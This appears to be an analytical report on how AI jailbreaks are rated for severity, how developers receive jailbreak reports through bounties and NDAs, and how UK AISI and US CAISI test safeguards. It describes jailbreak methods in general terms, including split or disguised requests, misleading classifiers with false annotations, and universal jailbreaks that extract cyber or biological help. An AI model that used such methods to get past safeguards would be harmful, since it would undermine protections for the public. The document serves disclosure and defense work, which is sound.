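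The quality of the model's answers counts toward capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the score should be lower because the attacker still needs enough expertise to pick out those two.

Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. A score of 0 ends the assessment at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Otherwise, the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think it is too low for the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something alarming in its own right, such as a new and well-hidden critical vulnerability in widely used software; no fix is expected soon; or the jailbreak is much worse in combination with other findings that are still open.

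It is unclear whether the third reason can raise the score of a jailbreak that scored zero for capability gain. A technique that adds no capability by itself might still be one step in a dangerous chain, but the draft ends the scoring before anyone considers that possibility.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

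### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's main worked example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging component. The vulnerability let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, and that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is then large, so the assessors score the other axes. If the technique works only on this vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth. If a trusted researcher has reported the technique privately, it may also score zero for discoverability. The total could be modest, but the assessors could raise the level because the model has found a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

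Now suppose someone does the same thing with a model today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so an attacker gains nothing by having the model find it. Capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. The level has changed only because other tools can now do what the model did in both cases.

This seems right as a measure of danger. An attacker who can run a free scanner doesn't need a jailbreak to find Log4Shell, and rushing to block the jailbreak would mostly inconvenience defenders. But it means scores go out of date. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in July might be CJS-0 by December if another company has released a comparable model by then. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

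The moving baseline also makes each developer's scores depend on how careful the others are. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, comparable jailbreaks of other companies' models add little to what attackers can already do and therefore score lower. Each developer might then correctly argue that fixing its own model would achieve nothing while the others remained vulnerable, so none would have much reason to go first. A developer can even make the baseline a weaker test by releasing another model of its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was among the models the company used to show that the Amazon jailbreak added little.

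Based on that retest, the Amazon researchers' demonstration would probably score zero for capability gain, making the jailbreak CJS-0. The scale would then turn Anthropic's main argument in the dispute into a general rule. The rule could still be a good one, but it would make the comparison more important, so assessors ought to try a technique on harder targets before scoring it zero.

### Problems with adding the scores

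Adding the scores can put very different jailbreaks at the same level. For example, one jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else. It gives expert-level help with a single vulnerability, requires a highly skilled user, and is known only to a trusted researcher. Another might score 1 on every axis, giving a little help on a few tasks to someone willing to make an effort. Both total 4, so they start at the same provisional level, wherever the boundaries between levels are.

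There is still a reasonable case for adding the scores. One might estimate the harm from a jailbreak by multiplying how much it adds to an attack, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how readily people can obtain and use it. If each extra point on an axis represents a several-fold increase, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying these quantities, as with logarithms. A score of zero would then represent a small quantity rather than none. This suits breadth, because a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage once, but not capability gain, where zero means that the attacker gains nothing. The draft therefore needs its special rule for that case.

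But the argument works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis. Anthropic says the levels are exponential in spirit, but gives no evidence that a step in discoverability multiplies the danger by as much as a step in capability gain.

The power to raise a level solves part of the problem. Anthropic's first reason for using it is that an output is severe enough on its own, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. That fits the jailbreak with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 almost perfectly. But the level in the most worrying narrow cases will then depend on an assessor's judgment, and two assessors who agree on all four scores may still disagree about the level.

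Assessors can raise a jailbreak's provisional level but not lower it, so they can't correct a total that is too high. For example, a jailbreak with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2 totals 7, while one with 4, 1, 1 and 0 totals 6. If the first is a fairly well-known trick that barely helps anyone, the assessors' only remedy is to raise the second one's level. If they do that often, high levels will come to mean less.

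Publishing all four scores alongside the level would let readers see whether a jailbreak reached its level by being very powerful or merely by being easy to find and use. Software vulnerability databases similarly list the components of a flaw's CVSS score next to the overall number.

### What publication does to a score

The scale includes discoverability, so a jailbreak's severity depends partly on whether anyone publishes the technique. A technique that took months to find scores zero on this axis if the researcher keeps it confidential. If the researcher posts it online, it gets the full score, and its severity level may rise even though the model hasn't changed. The danger does increase, since more people can now use the technique.

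The scale is less helpful for deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak. A developer might give a report a low level, partly because it is private, and delay the fix. When the embargo ends and the researcher publishes, the level rises while the jailbreak still works. The developer could avoid this by scoring each report twice, once under current conditions and once as if the technique were already public. The first score would show how urgent the danger is now, and the second how serious it would become if the technique were published before the fix.

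The scale also creates awkward incentives for researchers. If bounties were based on the CJS level, researchers who kept their findings private could be paid less than the same findings would earn after a leak. A developer could also blame a researcher for making a jailbreak critical by publishing it, even if the developer had left it unfixed for months.

A technique can also fit both ends of this axis. It can be so simple that many people would stumble on it, and still reach the developer through a trusted reporter who tells nobody else. The draft gives a full score for the first fact and zero for the second. The full score seems safer, because other people could still find the technique even if the reporter keeps it private.

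### How other scales compare

Days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it works in one exchange, in a longer conversation, or while a model carries out a long task by itself. Unlocks are the dangerous things the model provides, and CNAS, like Anthropic, ranks them lower if they are already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the actual prompt, which is useful because someone who has read only a general description may still have a lot of work to do.

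Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although depth matters a lot for hacking. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first answer might not get an attacker very far. The draft accounts for this indirectly, by giving more points for breadth if a technique covers more of the steps and for ease if the model does more of the work. CNAS, by contrast, offers no numbers and no way to combine its axes. Analysts can use its list to decide what to look at, but two analysts could agree on every item and still disagree about severity.

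The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, whereas CNAS's axes can apply to any field. If one technique got a model to write malware and also to help with a biological weapon, its CJS level would reflect only the malware. Extending the scale to a field such as biology would take more than new examples, because severity is harder to assess there. Assessors can test in an afternoon whether a scanner finds a particular vulnerability, but it is much harder to find out how far a model's answer would take someone beyond the published biology literature.

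0DIN, a bug bounty platform for AI models, has its own scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes it as a way to compare jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and impact, modeled on CVSS. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes separate scoring modules for subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. Each module scores a model's answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains, and these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an answer needs at least 70 percent to qualify for a bounty submission.

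The two systems can give opposite results. If a model recites most of a copyrighted book, JEF's copyright module should score the answer highly, since so much of it is prohibited content. A test of capability gain should score it low, since the user could have got the book from a library. JEF is easier to apply because software can score the text directly, without anyone testing rival models. But an answer might score well for containing the right terms and figures and still be useless to anyone who tried to follow it. Such scoring may be acceptable for a bounty platform, which needs a quick and consistent way to sort submissions, but it would be a poor basis for taking a model offline.

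Anthropic's draft follows CVSS more closely in form, and Resilient Cyber warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. For years, federal agencies used CVSS severity to set repair deadlines, even though a flaw can score high without anyone exploiting it. A federal directive has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure called SSVC, which takes exploitation into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber also cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

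The CJS scale avoids some of this because two of its four axes concern how easily attackers could use a jailbreak, but no axis covers whether they are already using it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could search its records for signs of the technique, and the results should probably count for more than an estimate of discoverability.

Resilient Cyber also complains that the scale ignores where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers. Companies that use AI models therefore have good reason to do their own assessments. Deployment matters less in the cases that Anthropic had in mind, where attackers use their own accounts to get help against someone else's systems, so what the model can reach inside a customer's network is irrelevant.

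### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, a rival to the CJS scale or perhaps its successor. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the framework, like the CJS scale, covers bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

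The Forum also uses four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The two parts add up to a final rating between low and critical. Separating them makes the effect of publication clearer, because posting a technique online changes its likelihood but not its severity.

The Forum describes some of its ratings more concretely than Anthropic did. A jailbreak gets the top rating for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets the top rating for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It gets a zero for discovery if finding the technique takes a lot of computing power, privileged access or specialized infrastructure.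 This is a better test than Anthropic's as Tom's Hardware describes it, because a trivial technique would not earn a zero merely for being kept secret by its finder.

The Forum also treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. If the ceiling works as its name suggests, a well-known trick of little use could no longer get a high rating on ease alone. This would fix a flaw in Anthropic's sum that the power to raise a level can't fix. As in Anthropic's draft, the baseline moves as other tools improve. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

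It is unclear whether any developer or agency has adopted either scale for grading real reports. The Forum's scale could have a wide reach if all its members used it, since they include most of the leading American developers.

### Who should give the score

The developer is in many ways the obvious choice to assess a jailbreak. It can run its model with and without safeguards, search its records for misuse, and start work the day a report arrives. Anthropic itself reviews the jailbreaks that researchers submit through its HackerOne program. But a developer has a lot to lose from a high score, which could alarm customers or lead a government to restrict the model.

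The rule against lowering a level offers only limited protection, because the developer still chooses the four scores. Most of its discretion lies in the first, capability gain. If it scores that as zero, nobody has to consider the other axes. That score depends on which rival tools the developer tests, how hard it tries with each, and whether it counts a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts.

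Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer to move the work to an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the summer and covers many faults besides jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' control but not end it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives, though it agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor.

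Even if an independent body owned the scale, a developer scoring its own models could still understate the severity of their jailbreaks. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assign the scores, since they could compare rival models more fairly than a developer could. But an agency that had already restricted a model would have a reason to rate the jailbreak as serious, so it should publish the tests behind its score where it can do so safely.

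Anthropic's draft does not name anyone to settle disagreements about scores. A researcher who thinks a score is too low can argue with the company or make the case publicly, but publishing the technique as proof would raise the score. A common scale would at least make such arguments more specific. With four separate scores, Sacks and Anthropic would have had to say whether they disagreed about how much the Amazon jailbreak added, how widely it worked, or both. An outside laboratory with access to the technique and the rival models could then have tested the disputed point.

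## How AI developers take in jailbreak reports

Some AI developers make it much easier than others for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Both pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, but require the finder to sign an NDA first. Anthropic also accepts cyber jailbreaks from anyone, with no NDA and no payment. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs.

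Paid programs of this kind are new. When Anthropic announced its first in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The two companies now run three standing programs for jailbreaks, on these terms:

| | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's cyber program | OpenAI's Bio Bounty |
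|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks, tested on set biology questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks, tested on set biology questions |
| Entry | By application | Open to anyone | By application |
| Highest payment | $35,000 | None | $50,000 |
| NDA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading | Unpublished rubric | Draft severity scale published at launch | Unpublished rubric |
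| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | The NDA covers all findings |

### Anthropic's bounty, open program and email address

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty began in 2024 as an invitation-only program that paid up to $15,000. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the current terms, which date from March. They raise the maximum to $35,000 and make the program permanent, with applications open all year. The scope is now limited to biological threats, so a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons would not qualify.

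Participants apply, sign the NDA, and then receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with its classifiers running. They try to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and reserves the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion".

Participants may tell others that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic, by contrast, may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

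The cyber program, which Anthropic opened on HackerOne in July 2026, is very different. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak, report it to other affected developers, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. They suspect outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic needed to show after the Fable 5 suspension that it could handle reports.

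That is probably part of the explanation, but cybersecurity and biology also differ. Security researchers have decades of experience in publishing attacks safely, and defenders can patch a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep dangerous biological answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop a participant from saying that a jailbreak once existed and no longer works.

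The lack of payment in the cyber program is also odd because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. An expert who spends weeks on a cyber jailbreak is now allowed to talk about it but isn't paid, while one who spends weeks on a biology jailbreak is paid but isn't allowed to talk about it.

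Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email. Its bounty for ordinary security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, but the policy of May 2026 asks anyone who finds one to send the company enough detail to reproduce it. Anthropic promises in the same policy to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but doesn't say whether this applies to emailed jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. The email route makes this claim too strong for Anthropic, though the route is useful only if someone reads the messages and replies.

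According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December report in Greek, a researcher and his collaborators at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards to the company in July. The researcher claims that Anthropic did not reply and that a jailbreak still works. This is unconfirmed, but if Anthropic did not reply, even an established security institution could not get an answer.

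### OpenAI's biology bounties and its Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI started with short bug bounty rounds, each for a particular product. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats. For the next round, on GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) took applications for only three weeks, and researchers who found a jailbreak outside a round had to wait for another one.

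In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a shorter test of five questions. The winning prompt had to work from a fresh chat and get answers to all five without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person to do this and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. An NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. The program is meant to cover GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, but OpenAI says it will tell its researchers about changes in scope, so outsiders may not know what is covered. OpenAI's pass mark is clearer than Anthropic's sliding scale because participants know that a prompt must succeed on every question. However, they can't see how OpenAI decides whether an answer succeeds.

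In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behavior that is not a conventional security vulnerability. It accepts, for example, prompt injections that hijack someone's AI agent and make it leak their data, if the attack works at least half the time. It does not accept jailbreaks; OpenAI's examples are making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

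Few people would want a company to pay for those examples, but they are little guide to the hard case, a jailbreak that gets substantial help with a cyberattack. OpenAI allows case-by-case exceptions for flaws that create a direct path to "user harm" and that it can fix in definite steps. But the user of a jailbroken model is usually the attacker, not the victim. A literal reading of the exception would therefore exclude many of the most serious jailbreaks, and a researcher would have to hope that OpenAI reads it more broadly.

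OpenAI demands a definite fix because of how it sees its bounty program. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported that the company told researchers the goal was to reward bug fixes and that it could not pay for "requests for general product improvements". OpenAI has separately argued that problems with model behavior do not suit bounties because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly.

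OpenAI's own practice suggests that individual jailbreak reports are useful even when the company can't fix the underlying weakness with one change. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the new model against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. Each reported jailbreak can therefore become a test for later models.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has given several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. It has said that fixes require long-term work, and has argued that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes the last two reasons from Google's policies.

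The first reason justifies ignoring someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them, since nobody else sees the insult. It doesn't justify ignoring a jailbreak that helps its user attack a hospital's network, because that attack harms other people. The second reason would be a good reply to a demand that Google stop every jailbreak, but not to a report of one that works.

Google refers people to the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out whether anyone acted on it. A second form is for content that is illegal in the user's country, and it carries a warning that filling it in does not guarantee any action. Both tools cover only a particular answer, with no place to explain the method that produced it, which an engineer would need to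 block other answers produced the same way.

Meta also excludes jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues quote the company as excluding some AI flaws because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is a real difficulty, but OpenAI handles it for prompt injections by requiring a 50 percent success rate, and Meta could set a threshold too.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, tells researchers that problems with its models are outside the scope of its bounty and that they should email its safety team. Barton-Cooper did so in October 2025. He reported a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

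Gleave had more success because of his contacts through FAR.AI, but his experience was still uneven. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to him but dispute how serious the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. The two also say they often had to contact staff they knew personally to get a finding to the right team.

Both men have a stake in better reporting channels, and one unanswered email from 2025 is weak evidence of how xAI usually handles reports. However, anyone can confirm that Google lacks a suitable form by opening the product.

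### What 264 vendors accept

The exclusions are also common outside the largest companies. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They chose the companies from lists by the market analyst Gartner and looked for policies on company websites, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no disclosure channel for 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. Only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies.

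The first figure is less informative about frontier developers than it seems. In the 2025 version of the study, only 8 percent of companies that provide models had no channel for reports, compared with 68 percent of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Many of those platforms are harder for an attacker to reach than a public chatbot. The typical frontier developer therefore has a channel for reports, but may refuse to consider a report about a jailbreak.

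Very few policies mention jailbreaks specifically. Of the eleven companies whose policies did, three accepted jailbreak reports and eight did not. Companies were more open to reports of prompt injection, which ten accepted and four refused. Nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model by querying it. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies welcome extraction reports because their own intellectual property is at stake. The numbers are too small to support precise percentages, but they fit a pattern in which companies are more willing to hear about harm to themselves or their customers than about harm to other people.

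The study also sorted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight companies said the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the behavior was to be expected. Five said researchers could not reproduce the flaws reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaws. OpenAI and Google emphasize the difficulty of fixing a model when they discuss jailbreaks, but this was the least common reason in the sample.

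Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups by their attitude to AI flaws. They called 46 proactive because their policies explain how to report such flaws or at least point to another channel. Another 115 had a reporting channel but said nothing clear about AI, and 103 either had no channel or refused AI reports. Google and Meta were among the most supportive because they describe in detail which AI flaws they accept, though a company with such a policy can still reject jailbreak reports.

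Finally, the study compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the same companies and 260 academic papers. Toxic or discriminatory output made up 26 percent of the incidents and misinformation 15 percent, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws such as leaked data and stolen models. Policy changes also tended to come later than the incidents and papers. About 70 percent of the policy changes that mentioned AI came in 2023 and 2024, compared with 45 percent of the incidents and 46 percent of the papers.

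This comparison is the weakest part of the study. The incidents come from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak. Some companies may have had no AI product to write a policy about before 2023. The preprint claimed to show that policies had lagged behind research and incidents, whereas the conference version says only that they may have. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so the study misses the new programs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

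### Does fear of liability explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may leave reports unanswered for legal reasons. If someone uses a jailbroken model to hurt people, the victims may sue the developer for negligence, and their case is easier if they can prove that the developer knew about the weakness. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models.

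The article has good evidence that companies worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and withdrew its support only after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start. But a company can want less liability without ignoring safety reports, and the article cites no internal document or former employee connecting the two.

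Ignoring an emailed report would also be a poor way to avoid creating a record, because the researcher still has a copy and an automated reply helps show that it arrived. A jury might think worse of a company that received screenshots of chemical weapon instructions and did nothing than of one that investigated and failed to find a complete fix. A company that was really afraid of knowing too much would do better to have no reporting channel, or only a thumbs-down button that carries no details.

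Liability could even make developers more responsive, because a prompt answer and a documented fix would help them show that they had taken reasonable care. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves assume something similar when they argue that liability and regulatory pressure give developers a growing reason to cooperate with outside reporting schemes. Liability may make a company more or less responsive, depending on whether its lawyers worry more about what it knew or what it failed to do.

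Developers may also fail to answer reports for simpler reasons. A safety inbox probably receives many complaints about rude or mistaken answers, and a small team can miss a serious report among them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that understaffing and disorganization may contribute. Fear of liability is another plausible cause, but nobody has yet shown that it led a developer to ignore a particular report.

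### The dispute over NDAs

Coordinated disclosure ordinarily includes a period of secrecy. If a participant in a biology bounty posted a working jailbreak online, anyone could use it until the developer blocked it, and the answers they collected would remain dangerous afterwards. An NDA gives the developer a legal remedy if a participant breaks it, and may also make the developer more comfortable sharing its test questions and details of its classifiers.

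The exact prompt used in a biology jailbreak may never be safe to publish, even after the developer has fixed the model. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on a competitor's, and small changes may revive it on the original. By contrast, once users have installed a patch for an image library, publishing the old attack does them little harm.

The NDAs at Anthropic and OpenAI cover much more than exact prompts and have no stated end date. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's bounty finds a technique that also works on models from OpenAI and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the terms do not clearly allow the participant to warn either company. The other models may then stay vulnerable, and the participant might have to give up OpenAI's $50,000 to keep the agreement with Anthropic.

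Anthropic's other policies are more sensible on this point. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each organization. In its security bounty, the company says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. It is hard to see why a flaw that exposes billing records should be easier to report to a competitor than one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

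Governments are in a similar position. US officials may learn of a finding because Anthropic has promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks. But a participant who thought Anthropic had wrongly left one out would need the company's consent to show the finding to an agency such as UK AISI, and so would be asking the company to help contradict its own judgment.

Anthropic also sets deadlines when it reports vulnerabilities in other organizations' software. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that in 2027 Anthropic will shorten the deadline for serious flaws, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. This reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public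 techniques. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, silencing one finder does not keep the technique from attackers for long.

An NDA may also deter people from taking part in a bounty program. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One said that the work suited them but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Moussouris wonders why anyone would sign one to tell an organization what is wrong with it, particularly when they may not get paid. Some jailbreakers instead post their findings on X, which NDAs are meant to prevent.

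It is hard to tell how many good researchers the companies lose this way. Forum comments are weak evidence. Both companies have kept their programs going and raised their rewards, which might mean that the programs were working well or that too few skilled people had applied.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and argue that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They give no example of a company using an NDA to hide a serious flaw, though an effective NDA would tend to conceal such examples. The NDAs' terms are better evidence for the claim, because a ban on mentioning even resolved jailbreaks prevents a participant from saying, for example, that a developer took eight months to fix one. That information would barely help an attacker but could greatly embarrass the developer.

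### How the programs could change

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but narrowing them. Participants would still have to keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed, and they could notify governments and other affected developers.

The exception for other developers looks like the easiest improvement, because it gives the information to people who can use it to repair their own models. General publication needs more care, because some jailbreaks are so simple that a one-sentence description is enough to reproduce them. If the deadline passed before a fix, publishing that description would give readers a working attack. For these jailbreaks, the participant might publish only the date of the report, the jailbreak's severity and whether it still worked.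 That would keep some pressure on the developer without revealing the method.

They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics, in enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a submission qualifies. At present, a finding that one company treats as an emergency might hardly interest another, and a participant whose submission is rejected can't tell whether the jailbreak was weak or the developer didn't want to admit it was strong. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade harshly.

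Publishing a complete biology rubric would be dangerous, because the criteria for a correct answer are partly a set of instructions. But a developer could publish the number of questions, how much detail it expects, and how payment rises with accuracy, while keeping the questions and answer key secret. Anthropic could also explain the levels of its biology scale, much as it did for its draft cyber scale.

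Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent expert to hear appeals of disputed grades. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and each such decision would count toward published statistics. Appeals would most help participants whose submissions the company rejects but who remain bound by the NDA, since they now have the least protection. The expert would need access to dangerous material, so developers would probably have to agree on a few vetted people. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would hand grading to an independent clearinghouse.

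The article's last request to individual developers is to take reports all year and across many kinds of harm, instead of opening a program for a month or two around one product. In biology, both Anthropic and OpenAI had already dropped short windows by the time the article appeared. The gaps are now mostly in other subjects. Anthropic's open cyber program covers only Fable 5, and OpenAI's published terms offer no regular way to report cyber jailbreaks, even though OpenAI rates its newest model as its most capable at hacking.

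## Government institutes that test safeguards: UK AISI and US CAISI

Testers at UK AISI and CAISI work with developers, who take part voluntarily. The testers often start before the public can use the model, and they know far more about its defenses than most outside researchers, who attack a finished product and can't be sure that anyone will read their report. UK AISI says the work helps governments learn about the risks of AI and helps developers secure their systems.

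CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. When it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to advise both companies on safety improvements. The two institutes still work together.

### How a test runs

The fullest public accounts of the testing come from the companies whose safeguards were tested. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. Each company had an interest in presenting the work favorably, but the accounts agree on how it was done, and UK AISI confirms that both companies gave it tools and details that are not public.

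The developer starts by supplying versions of the model that ordinary users never see, such as a "helpful-only" version with some or all of its safeguards removed. For the tutoring model described earlier, testers could ask this version for an essay, then check whether a jailbreak of the protected version gets one as good. Anthropic supplied a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. It also let testers attack prototypes of its classifiers before deploying them.

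Testers also get inside information. Anthropic gave them documents on the design of its safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about, and the specific requests it prohibits. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a change of wording had brought a request closer to succeeding. An ordinary attacker learns only that the request failed. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could examine the others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

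The institutes mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which Xander Davies of UK AISI described in a talk as recipes for consistently getting accurate, harmful information through a process that takes many exchanges with the model (Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). OpenAI explains this priority in its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The company expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one, the attack takes far more effort and the model does the task less well.

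For biology, OpenAI similarly assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with troubleshooting, though it calls this a hypothesis. The priority makes sense for long attacks but would be a mistake when the attacker needs only one good answer.

Testers report their findings to the developer throughout the test. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that testers could follow up on a result. Anthropic reports daily contact with testers during critical periods.

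### From findings to fixes

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports for OpenAI. In response, the company re-engineered parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers. Some of the flaws were in how OpenAI had assembled the product, which let harmful material go in or come out without triggering the moderation system, and testers could not have found these by attacking only the model.

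At Anthropic, government testers misled early classifiers with false annotations and got past others by disguising harmful requests or splitting them up. Anthropic made specific repairs for some of these problems, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This is further evidence against Google's view that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the restructuring took, and when it published its account it was still using another universal jailbreak, recently built with an automated system, to improve its defenses.

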